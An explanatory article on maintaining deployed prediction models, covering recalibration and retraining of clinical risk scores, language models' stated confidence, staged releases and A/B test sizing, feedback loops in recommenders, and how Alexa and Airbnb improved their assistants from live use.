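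Recalibration can't separate patients who get the same score from the model. If older flu patients without a fever get the same low score as healthy people, any correction based on the score alone raises both equally, and only retraining can help. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises that researchers may need to re-estimate a model's coefficients when the effects of its predictors have changed. Using one correction for everyone can also leave the model overestimating risk in one group and underestimating it in another, which multicalibration tries to prevent.

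### What years of clinical data show

A model's ranking of cases by risk often changes less over time than its calibration. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, researchers built models to predict kidney injury using 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on patients up to 2012. The AUC, which measures ranking, stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions.

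Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared update strategies in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They used data on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009 to fit a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, then followed 10,948 patients over the next 24 quarters. After each quarter they updated the model and tested it on the next. They repeated this with intervals of up to two years.

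| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, quarterly updates | AUC, quarterly updates | AUC, two-yearly updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.605 |
| Refit the model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.601 |

A quarter had only about 456 patients and 60 deaths, too few to estimate 15 numbers well. Refitting became competitive when the researchers waited for more data. The benefit of recalibration looks clear but small. About 13% of the later patients died, and giving everyone a 13% risk would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115, which even the best strategy barely beat. The test was also easier than real use because each quarterly update used deaths within a year of the transplant, which a hospital wouldn't know by the next quarter.

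In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many new labels each update needs. The score uses a US high school student's other survey answers to estimate whether the student reports having attempted suicide in the past year. They fixed the score on 2015 data and applied it to surveys from 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but actual attempts were 17.5% below the predicted number in 2017 and about 10% below it in 2023.

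For each survey, the researchers updated the score using a sample of 250 to 4,000 students, tested it on students from other sampling areas, and repeated this 50 times. They counted a score as closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10.

- With 250 labels, a sample contained only about 19 to 27 reported attempts. Refitting lowered the AUC by around 0.04, and the intercept shift had a better Brier score than refitting in every repetition.
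- With 1,000 labels, the intercept shift gave close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, adjusting the slope as well did so in 66% to 84%, and refitting in 22% to 70%.
- With 2,000 labels, the intercept shift succeeded in 92% to 100%.

These numbers depend on how common the outcome is. If it were ten times rarer, 2,000 labels would contain only about 20 events. The score's slope also stayed close to 1 throughout, which favored the intercept shift. The result therefore doesn't show that adjusting the intercept alone is enough when the meaning of the predictors changes.

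In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updates based on few labels mostly added random error. Similarly, in simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were further from perfect calibration than the original when event rates were constant. Updating on a fixed schedule can therefore make a well-calibrated model slightly worse.

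Data from other hospitals show that recalibration doesn't always restore a model's accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated them when their calibration drifted. The model of death needed two recalibrations and the model of pneumonia needed four, which kept both calibrated but didn't restore their accuracy. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy after six recalibrations.

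Recalibration also assumes that the outcomes show what would have happened without the prediction. Suppose a model correctly gives some patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. Only 20% of them fall ill, so the model seems to have overestimated their risk. If the hospital then lowers the prediction to 20%, doctors may stop giving the treatment that halved the risk. This feedback loop is a reason not to let software recalibrate a medical model unsupervised. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) suggest withholding predictions from some randomly chosen patients, but acknowledge that this brings substantial challenges.

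### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A closed testing procedure uses statistical tests to decide how much of a model to change. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes one that starts by comparing the original model with a complete refit. For a model with 15 numbers and a 5% false-alarm rate, it works like this:

1. Refit the model on recent cases. Keep the original unless refitting lowers twice the total log loss by more than 25.0.
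2. Otherwise, shift only the intercept. Stop there unless refitting beats this version by more than 23.7.
3. Otherwise, adjust the intercept and slope. Stop there unless refitting still wins by more than 22.4.
4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

A refit with more adjustable numbers fits past data better by chance, and the thresholds allow for this. Suppose refitting improves on the original by 40 and on the intercept shift by 10. Only the first difference passes its threshold, so the team shifts the intercept.

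The first test checks for 15 kinds of change at once, which makes it weak at detecting a simple one. If a test of the intercept alone would detect a certain shift 90% of the time, this test detects it only about half the time. It also doesn't prevent refitting on too little data. In the lung transplant study, the procedure chose a full refit five times when it used a single quarter of data, and the AUC fell to 0.575. When it used two quarters, it never chose a refit, and the AUC was 0.601.

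A team can also wait to update a model until monitoring finds a problem. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring prompted one retraining and two recalibrations, which kept the model better calibrated than leaving it unchanged.

### Updating after every outcome

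Online recalibration adjusts the correction continually as outcomes arrive. In its simplest form, with the predicted probability p, the corrected probability q and a small step size η, each outcome y changes the two numbers in Platt scaling:

new b = b + η × (y − q)

new a = a + η × (y − q) × logit(p)

If a = 1, b = 0 and η = 0.1, and an event predicted at 80% doesn't happen, b falls to −0.08 and a to 0.89. The next 80% prediction then becomes 76%. With a larger step size η, recalibration adapts faster but reacts more to chance.

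Gupta and Ramdas use a more efficient version of this idea. They prove that its total log loss will exceed that of the best fixed Platt correction, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Because even the best Platt correction may be poor, they add a step called calibeating, which replaces each forecast with the rate at which events happened after similar forecasts. If events forecast at 70% to 80% have happened 85% of the time, the system forecasts 85%. In one simulation, the data drifted so far that the model's predictions became the reverse of the truth. The online method then learned a negative slope and reversed the ranking, which recalibration usually preserves.

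Feng and colleagues tested a more cautious method on 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020. The original model predicted which patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition whose diagnosis became less common over the period. Their method starts from the original model and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. It lowered a measure of miscalibration from 1.53 to 0.45, where zero is ideal, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.907. Combining the original model with one they repeatedly refitted on all earlier data raised the AUC to 0.925.

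The method limits how much worse than the original it can be on average over the whole period, but it can still do worse in a particular week or for a particular group of patients. Online methods also have to wait for the true outcomes.

### Language models and their stated confidence

A language model provides two kinds of confidence. Token probabilities are the chances it assigns to possible next pieces of text. Stated confidence is a number it writes when asked how sure it is. These can differ, partly because token probabilities apply to wording, so a model that strongly favors one answer may still divide its probability among several ways of expressing it.

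Models that have only learned to predict text usually have well-calibrated token probabilities. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the later training that turns them into assistants makes this calibration much worse. One cause is that the reward models used in this training, which score answers in place of people, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. The confidence a model states can then be a better guide than its token probabilities, but it is usually too high as well. *Position* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse still.

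Recent measurements of models' stated confidence vary widely with the model and the task. In *ConfidenceBench*, 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, including deliberately unknowable ones, and stated their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and Claude was somewhat underconfident. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), three leading models had an ECE of 0.12 or 0.13 when filling gaps in proofs, while weaker models' stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 points.

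*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. In one set of 123 answers, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Recalibration could lower the average confidence to 83%, but it can't show which answers are wrong if nearly all of them have the same confidence.

The conjecture forecasts were further off but more informative. In pairs of one conjecture the model went on to settle and one it didn't, the settled conjecture had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. Selection may explain part of the error, because the model included only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance, and choosing the highest estimates tends to choose the most overestimated ones.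 The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would rate conjectures that someone else had picked.

Platt scaling works on stated probabilities too. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies it to a language model's forecasts and adds a separate intercept shift for each source of questions. The method keeps these shifts small unless the data clearly support larger ones, so the correction for a source with few past questions comes mostly from the other sources' data.

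Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities by rewarding it according to a proper scoring rule, but this doesn't always work. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after such training, the success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, which estimates accuracy from the model's internal activity and steers the stated confidence toward that estimate. This reduced calibration error in all the models tested.

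### Recalibration in the strict sense

Recalibration in the strict sense changes only the probability attached to an answer. People sometimes also say they have "recalibrated" a chatbot when they have rewritten its prompt, revised the reviewers' rubric or changed the reward signal used in training. A new prompt or reward can change the answers, and a new rubric changes which answers count as right.

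Any of these changes can make an existing correction wrong. Suppose a chatbot states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, so the team converts 95% to 80%. A better prompt then raises its accuracy to 90%, but it still states 95%. The old correction now understates the chatbot's accuracy, and the team needs newly labeled answers to estimate a new one.

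## How an updated model is tested and released

Recalibration helps when a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are off. Other confirmed faults need a different repair, and the cause usually points to the right one:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | The model is sound, but its inputs or labels are wrong | A hospital's records switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit |
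| Change a prompt or rule | Someone can state the right behavior in words | A shop's chatbot still quotes the old return period |
| Retrain | The model hasn't learned a pattern, and enough labeled cases contain it | A flu model misses older patients without a fever |
| Roll back | The fault began with a recent release | A new instruction makes a coding assistant's code worse |

Rolling back is often the fastest response because the old version already exists. Anthropic withdrew its instruction to keep replies short on April 20, 2026, four days after adding it, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. But rolling back loses some of what the newer version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's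 correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Companies that rent a model may not be able to roll back, since vendors retire old versions on published schedules, as Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*.

A new prompt takes effect immediately, but it can disrupt tasks that nobody meant to change. Prompts may also need rewriting when the model changes. The company Tursio spent a couple of months converting its prompts the first time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the routine that cut this to a couple of weeks. The team tests the new model, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail, repeats these steps until everything passes, and then runs the regression tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises teams to request one exact model version where the provider allows it, so that the model doesn't change without warning.

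Retraining takes the most preparation. The policy of Sadeghian and colleagues retrains only if a detector has signaled drift, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Over 30 runs on one stream with a known moment of drift, this policy retrained 60 times before that moment, compared with 510 times for a policy that responded to every signal. Some of those early retrainings may have been useful, because the data also drifted naturally. The cautious policy scored better overall only if one retraining counted as much as about 64 wrong predictions.

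### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the timing as a question of total cost:

total cost = (number of retrainings × cost of each) + (number of errors × cost of each)

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month and retraining costs as much as 500 errors. If retraining lowers the error rate by one percentage point, it avoids 100 errors a month and pays for itself in five months.

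They also prove that over T periods, the best plan contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate. In the example, α is 500/10,000 = 0.05. If L is 0.1 percentage points, the limit over eight months is 8 − √(0.05/0.001), or about 0.9, so the team shouldn't retrain. Drift alarms don't account for these costs, and Regol and colleagues found that such alarms trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive.

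A fixed schedule can also be more accurate. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy after the change:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
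| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its retrainings before the real change occurred. ADWIN rarely detected gradual change. Alarms did better only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that advantage could be due to chance.

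When training and deployment took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped because the previous one was still running. Under the error-threshold policy, however, accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7% when the process was slow, because there was less opportunity to waste retrainings early on. If the model instead learned a little from every case, the choice of policy made no practical difference. That result comes from a simple linear model that received each true outcome immediately, which few deployed systems do.

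Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured energy use as well as accuracy. Their models predicted failures of disks and computing jobs, using data from Backblaze, Alibaba and Google. With the best of three drift detectors, retraining after an alarm used less energy than retraining on a schedule, by around 7% on the Backblaze data, 40% on Alibaba's and 10% on Google's, without lowering the AUC. But the best detector differed between datasets, so a team that has to choose one in advance can't count on the full savings. On the Alibaba data, one detector never raised an alarm, and the model's AUC was at least 4% lower as a result. On the Google data, two detectors raised so many alarms that the resulting retraining used more energy than retraining daily.

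Retraining less often may save more computing time than a better alarm. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) used ten kinds of model to predict sales of tens of thousands of products from two datasets. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75% with little loss of accuracy. Most models' errors rose by less than 5% even when they were not retrained for a year. However, demand was stable in both datasets, so a business with rapidly changing products should test different schedules on its own past data before retraining less often. An alarm can then supplement the chosen schedule by detecting sudden failures.

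### When an update breaks what worked

Retraining can make a model worse at things it already did well, because fitting its parameters to new cases can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Researchers call this forgetting. In a mild example from Dasari's loan data, a model that learned from every case reached 71.5% accuracy without full retraining but 70.2% with scheduled retraining, because each replacement started from a small set of recent loans. Including older cases in the training data can reduce forgetting, but training then uses more energy. In tests by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, scheduled retraining on recent data alone used almost 25% less energy than retraining on the full history, with nearly the same AUC.

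Average accuracy can rise even as some answers turn from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these reversals negative flips and measures them like this:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases

Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new model corrects 90 of the 200 errors but gets 50 of the 800 previously correct answers wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, and the negative flip rate is 5% (50 of 1,000). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the 800 questions that the old model got right, which gives 6.25%. The new model makes 160 errors, and the update caused 31% of them. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the negative flip impact.

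Some flips are only random variation between runs. To separate these from real changes, Xu and Wu put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant and shifted a question's success rate by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 53.0%. GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 17 of them and reliably worse on six.

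On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored surface format. Format changes can still break software that relies on the old format. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one newer Claude model wrapped its outputs in extra data and another returned an error instead of the requested format.

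Reversals are more likely in cases the old model only narrowly got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains this for classifiers using the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. If an update shrinks the margin, a slight further shift can change the answer. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more reversals when the new language model was only slightly better than the old one. It reduced reversals and preserved most of the gains by adding a small component that keeps the new model's answers compatible with the old one's.

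A team could also keep both models and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which requests were risky, but no signal worked best for every task and update. The newer model's confidence was the strongest signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code.

### Releasing in stages

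Because tests can't predict everything that will happen in use, teams expose an update to real traffic step by step:

1. **Regression tests.** The team runs the new version on core tasks and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or much of the document collection changes.
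2. **Silent running.** In a shadow deployment, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's replies. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this tests the model with real batch sizes and prompt lengths. The ride-hailing company Uber used shadow tests for over 75% of its critical online uses in 2025.
3. **A small share of users.** In a canary release, a small part of the traffic goes to the new version. Uber's software automatically restores the old one if errors, delays or hardware use pass a limit.
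4. **An A/B test.** The team assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares outcomes.
5. **Full release.** Almost everyone gets the new version, while the old one stays available for a rollback.
6. **A holdback group.** A few randomly chosen users stay on the old version for weeks or months, which can reveal slow effects.

Silent running can't show how users would respond to the updated model's replies, because users never see them. For an agent, the team also has to simulate the tools, as OpenAI does in its replays.

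In the version of a canary that Sadeghian and colleagues tested, the new model handles 20% of traffic until 300 of its cases have labels. It then handles all traffic for another 600 labeled cases while the old model makes predictions in the background. The final decision depends on the cases that only one model gets right:

z = (cases only the new model gets right − cases only the old model gets right) / √(total of both)

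If the new model does better on 24 of these cases and the old one on 16, z is 8/√40, or about 1.26, which meets the policy's minimum of 1. A conventional one-sided test requires stronger evidence, with a minimum of 1.64.

The canary also delayed or rejected many models that would have helped. When one retraining counted no more than one wrong prediction, switching off the canary improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. Switching it off also removed rollbacks and led to more retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staged release. The score also counted every error equally, and a canary is easier to justify if a bad release could do serious harm.

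Changes to prompts need the same treatment. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff missed the faults in its coding assistant partly because they used different builds from the public. The company has promised to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the system prompt more broadly and release changes gradually, with a waiting period before wider release.

### How many users an A/B test needs

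A canary release can reveal a serious fault with far fewer users than it needs to measure a small improvement. An older post by Uber estimates that it takes about 18,000 users across both versions to rule out, with 90% confidence, a 3% worsening in a measure that averages around 0.8.

For an A/B test of a yes-or-no outcome, a common rule of thumb gives the number of users in each group, or arm:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

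Here p is the normal rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 16 gives a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. It is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.

Suppose half of an assistant's users complete their task, and the team wants to detect a relative rise of 0.3%. The rate would go from 50% to 50.15%, so d is 0.0015:

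16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0015² ≈ 1.78 million

The test therefore needs about 1.8 million users per arm. Detecting a 3% relative rise, which is ten times as large, would take only about 18,000 per arm. Many changes are too small for a company with few users to measure with such a test, and "no significant difference" may only mean that the test had too few users.

Teams that check results continuously also need a statistical method designed for it, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Uber tried a method that treated sessions as independent, although sessions by the same person tend to be alike. It raised false alarms in just over 30% of cases. A method that accounted for this similarity reduced the rate to 5%.

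Holdback groups have the same limits. With a 50% baseline and 100,000 users held back from a much larger population, the smallest difference the team has an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.44 percentage points. A gap that widens over time can also be hard to interpret, because the new version may be getting better or the old one may be getting worse.

### When a model learns from its own effects

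A model can change the data that it will later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise while that model is in use. Each retraining then picks a new model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

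The process settles at a model θ* that is performatively stable, which means that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ*)

Suppose 20% of users would play a song without any promotion. A music service gives songs with higher predicted interest a better position, and each percentage point of predicted interest adds half a point to the share who play the song:

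next prediction = 20% + 0.5 × current prediction

The prediction starts at 20% and rises to 30%, 35%, 37.5% and eventually 40%. At 40% it matches the data, so a calibration check would show no error, although half the plays come from the promotion. If each point of prediction added more than one point of plays, the prediction would keep rising until it reached 100%.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, summarizes the general result that retraining reaches a fixed point if the model's influence on the data is small. He also proves that, with suitable limits on the model's parameters, retraining can move toward a real and lasting pattern in the data even when that influence is large. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

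A model's estimates can stabilize and still be wrong about what people want. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender whose positive decisions raised the chance of a positive response by 20 percentage points and whose negative decisions lowered it by the same amount. The model started out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps with retraining, its estimates had settled about 20 points above one group's true interest and 20 points below the other's.

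The same rule can lock in an early mistake. Suppose 55% of a group of users are interested in gardening, but the first model estimates 45%, and the system recommends only topics above 50%. It doesn't recommend gardening, so only 35% respond to the topic. Retraining lowers the estimate to 35%, and the system still doesn't recommend gardening. If the first estimate had been 51%, the system would have recommended gardening, 75% would have responded, and retraining would have raised the estimate to 75%. In both cases, the new estimate matches the response data, but the first estimate influenced that data by determining whether the system recommended gardening.

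Ordinary tests may not detect bias that a model learns from its own outputs. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that only recommended items receive feedback, so adding that feedback to the test data builds the same bias into the test. Accuracy may even rise, as in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), where image classifiers that learned partly from their own labels became more accurate and more biased. Alexa learns from its own rewrites of requests, which carries a similar risk.

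Random exploration can break the loop. If the system recommends gardening to a few randomly chosen users despite its low estimate, the team will find that 75% respond when they see the topic, compared with 35% when they don't. These users may get worse recommendations for a while, so the group has to stay small.

The team can also correct for how likely users were to see each item, using the same inverse weighting as for risk-weighted samples. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulated a system that recommends scientific papers and learns from users' responses. The system recommended fewer and fewer papers from other fields unless this correction was applied, which kept their share stable. The team still needs exploration to learn about items that nobody had a chance to see.

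An untouched comparison group gives a more direct measure of the system's influence. The music service could show some users songs in random order and keep their data out of training. A holdback group on the previous model wouldn't work, because that model also influences what its users play. The system can still affect an untouched group indirectly, for example when friends share a song that the service has promoted.

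## What monitoring has changed in digital assistants

A randomized comparison can show that an update improved a digital assistant, but seldom which part of the work behind the update caused the improvement. Amazon, Airbnb, Meta and OpenAI have described how they changed an assistant in response to live use. In some cases people judged the replies, while in others the evidence came from what users did next and software made the corrections.

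### How Alexa learned from users who tried again

When Amazon's Alexa heard "play maj and dragons", it replied that it couldn't find the artist. Some users gave up, some asked for pop music instead, and some spoke more clearly until Alexa understood "play imagine dragons". Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, used these second attempts to correct the request for everybody. Their system, which was running by 2019, worked like this:

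1. Take three months of anonymized logs from millions of users and split them into sessions, in which at most 45 seconds pass between one request and the next.
2. Replace each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of one request count together.
3. Mark how each session ended. It failed if the user interrupted Alexa, for example with "stop", or left after Alexa couldn't carry out the request. Any other ending counts as a success.
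4. Count how often each request led to another request, to success or to failure.
5. For each request, find the version that most often leads to success. If that is a different request, store it as a rewrite for Alexa to look up.

The counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. If s is the original request and t a possible rewrite, then:

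score(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ Pₙ(t | s)

Pₙ(t | s) is the probability that a user who starts with s is asking for t after n more requests. The score is therefore the chance that a session starting with s ends successfully at t.

Suppose that after "play maj and dragons", 60% of users give up, 30% say "play imagine dragons" and 10% say "play dragons". Half of those who say "play dragons" then say "play imagine dragons", and the other half give up. If "play imagine dragons" works 90% of the time, its score is (0.30 + 0.10 × 0.5) × 0.9, or 31.5%. The original request never works, so the system replaces it with "play imagine dragons". Everyone who makes the original request, including the 60% who would have given up, then gets one that works 90% of the time. This assumes that those 60% wanted the same band as the users who persisted.

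In an A/B test lasting over two weeks, rewriting lowered the defect rate by more than 30%. The figure appears to cover only requests for which the system had a rewrite, so it doesn't mean that Alexa's overall errors fell by 30%. Amazon detected failed exchanges by running a model on the user's words and Alexa's reply, and the paper doesn't report how accurate that model was.

The system learned its rewrites without any manual annotation, as Ponnusamy and colleagues say, but people checked them. Before release, annotators labeled 5,679 pairs of requests and rewrites and found 93.4% of the rewrites accurate. They judged that 12 rewrites helped for every one that did harm. Three months after release, the ratio in live data was 11.8 to 1. Amazon also sent a sample of traffic to annotators every week. The components that turned speech into text and interpreted it were trained on human labels,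 as usual.

The random assignment is good evidence that the rewrites, which came from monitoring live traffic, caused the improvement. Users supplied the corrections by trying again, and software collected them. Human review mainly gave Amazon confidence that the rewrites were safe to use. This case is therefore evidence against the idea that assistants improve mainly because people read their output, although the test can't show how well human-written corrections would have done.

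Users' second attempts could also lead the system to make wrong rewrites. It rewrote "play carter five by lil wayne" as a request for *Carter Four*, probably because people had settled for the older album while Alexa couldn't play the newer one. To limit such errors, the team compared results with and without each rewrite and withdrew the rewrites that made results significantly worse.

### When Alexa learned from its own rewrites

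Rewriting users' requests changed the logs from which the system learned. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of users who wanted the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa heard as "play theme". The system learned to rewrite this as "play team by lorde", and users got their song. In the next round of training, the log showed satisfied users saying "play theme", so the model treated the request as successful and dropped the rewrite. Users then got the wrong result and rephrased again until the model had enough failures to restore the rewrite, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

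If Alexa changes a good request, "play la da dee", to "play lady", the user has to correct it. Treating the rewrite as the user's own words then makes the original request look faulty in the log, although the rewrite caused the failure.

The 2022 version therefore checks whether each rewrite helps. It compares exchanges in which Alexa used the rewrite with exchanges in which it left the request alone, and estimates α, the probability that the rewrite succeeds more often. It also measures how closely the user's next request resembles the rewrite in spelling and sound, on a scale ρ from 0 to 1. A close resemblance suggests that the rewrite missed what the user wanted. The model then links the user's original words directly to the next request, bypassing the rewrite, with this weight:

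1 − α^(1 + ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, the weight is 0.15 for a rewrite that is 90% likely to be an improvement and 0.91 for one that is 20% likely to be. The model can therefore learn from good rewrites and largely ignore bad ones.

In an A/B test of nearly six weeks, the new version reduced defects compared with the earlier rewriting system by 22.7% in German, 25.8% in English and 31.2% in French, with three other languages in between. The new version contained a second change. When Alexa has to ask which playlist a song should go on, for example, the program condenses the exchange into one complete request before learning from it. The test didn't separate the effects of the two changes.

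An offline test gives more direct evidence about the feedback loop. As the team retrained both models on new user feedback, the old model became worse at choosing rewrites and the new one became better. Both versions still relied on a model to classify which exchanges had gone well. If a popular rewrite suddenly stopped working, it would also take a lot of negative feedback to outweigh its good record. Amazon relied on separate, more frequently updated checks to catch such cases.

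### Alexa since its rebuilding

Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant around language models as Alexa+. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated transcript of a talk by Amazon staff, reports that when engineers found a bug, they added an example of the right behavior to the model's instructions, but accuracy fell as the examples accumulated. Some examples contradicted each other, and irrelevant details made the model less accurate. For instance, a list of the lights in a house helped it respond to "turn on the lights" but made it worse at playing music. The engineers removed many of the examples and redesigned the software that the model calls so that it needed less explanation. The talk gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention whether the older rewriting system is still in use.

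People still review some of Alexa's interactions with users, a practice that became controversial in 2019. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes these as "an extremely small sample" of interactions. A reviewer might notice that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston, or judge whether an answer about current events was accurate. Amazon doesn't state the size of the sample or how much the reviews improve Alexa.

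Automated graders and users also help with monitoring. *From Demo to Production*, by Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, describes using a language model to judge Alexa+ video searches, especially those that look so easy that customers won't forgive a failure. In TechRadar's *Alexa is just more delightful says Amazon's VP of Alexa and Echo*, Amazon's head of Alexa explains that users can also report a fault by telling Alexa about it. For example, a minority disliked the new voices, and Amazon now offers a wider range.

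### Airbnb's support staff as reviewers

At Airbnb, the people who judged the assistant were also its users. The assistant finds relevant policies and drafts replies for customer support staff, who decide what to send. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, 40 of these staff labeled more than 5,000 live cases while helping customers in the United States. For each case they did four things:

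1. They chose the better of two draft replies.
2. They recorded whether they would use it, and why.
3. They marked which of the retrieved documents were relevant.
4. They added any information that the assistant had failed to find.

Each person labeled about 11 cases a day and handled about as much other work as colleagues who labeled nothing. In a later test, each step took a median of one to two minutes, which would add up to roughly an hour a day. Some cases took much longer.

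Airbnb's previous method was to have people label logs and simulated conversations afterward, partly in spreadsheets, and one update took three months. With live labels, the cycle shortened to weeks. The team compared the existing system with versions trained on further offline labels and on live labels:

| Measure | Baseline | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the first 75 (recall) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
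| Relevant documents among the top eight (precision) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of the reply | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between documents cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Recall rose by 7.4 percentage points in total. Training on offline labels alone raised it by 3.6 points, so about half the gain came from training on more labels of either kind. The comparison also favored the live labels, because they came from the same live labeling project as the test cases.

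An automated filter may account for much of the remaining difference. Before training, a language model removed examples that looked inconsistent or ignored instructions, including 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. Without this filter, training on live labels gave the same recall (0.670), precision (0.394) and citation overlap (0.112) as training on offline labels, though helpfulness (0.696) and correctness (0.880) were still slightly higher. Live human labels may have needed automated cleaning before they improved the search for documents.

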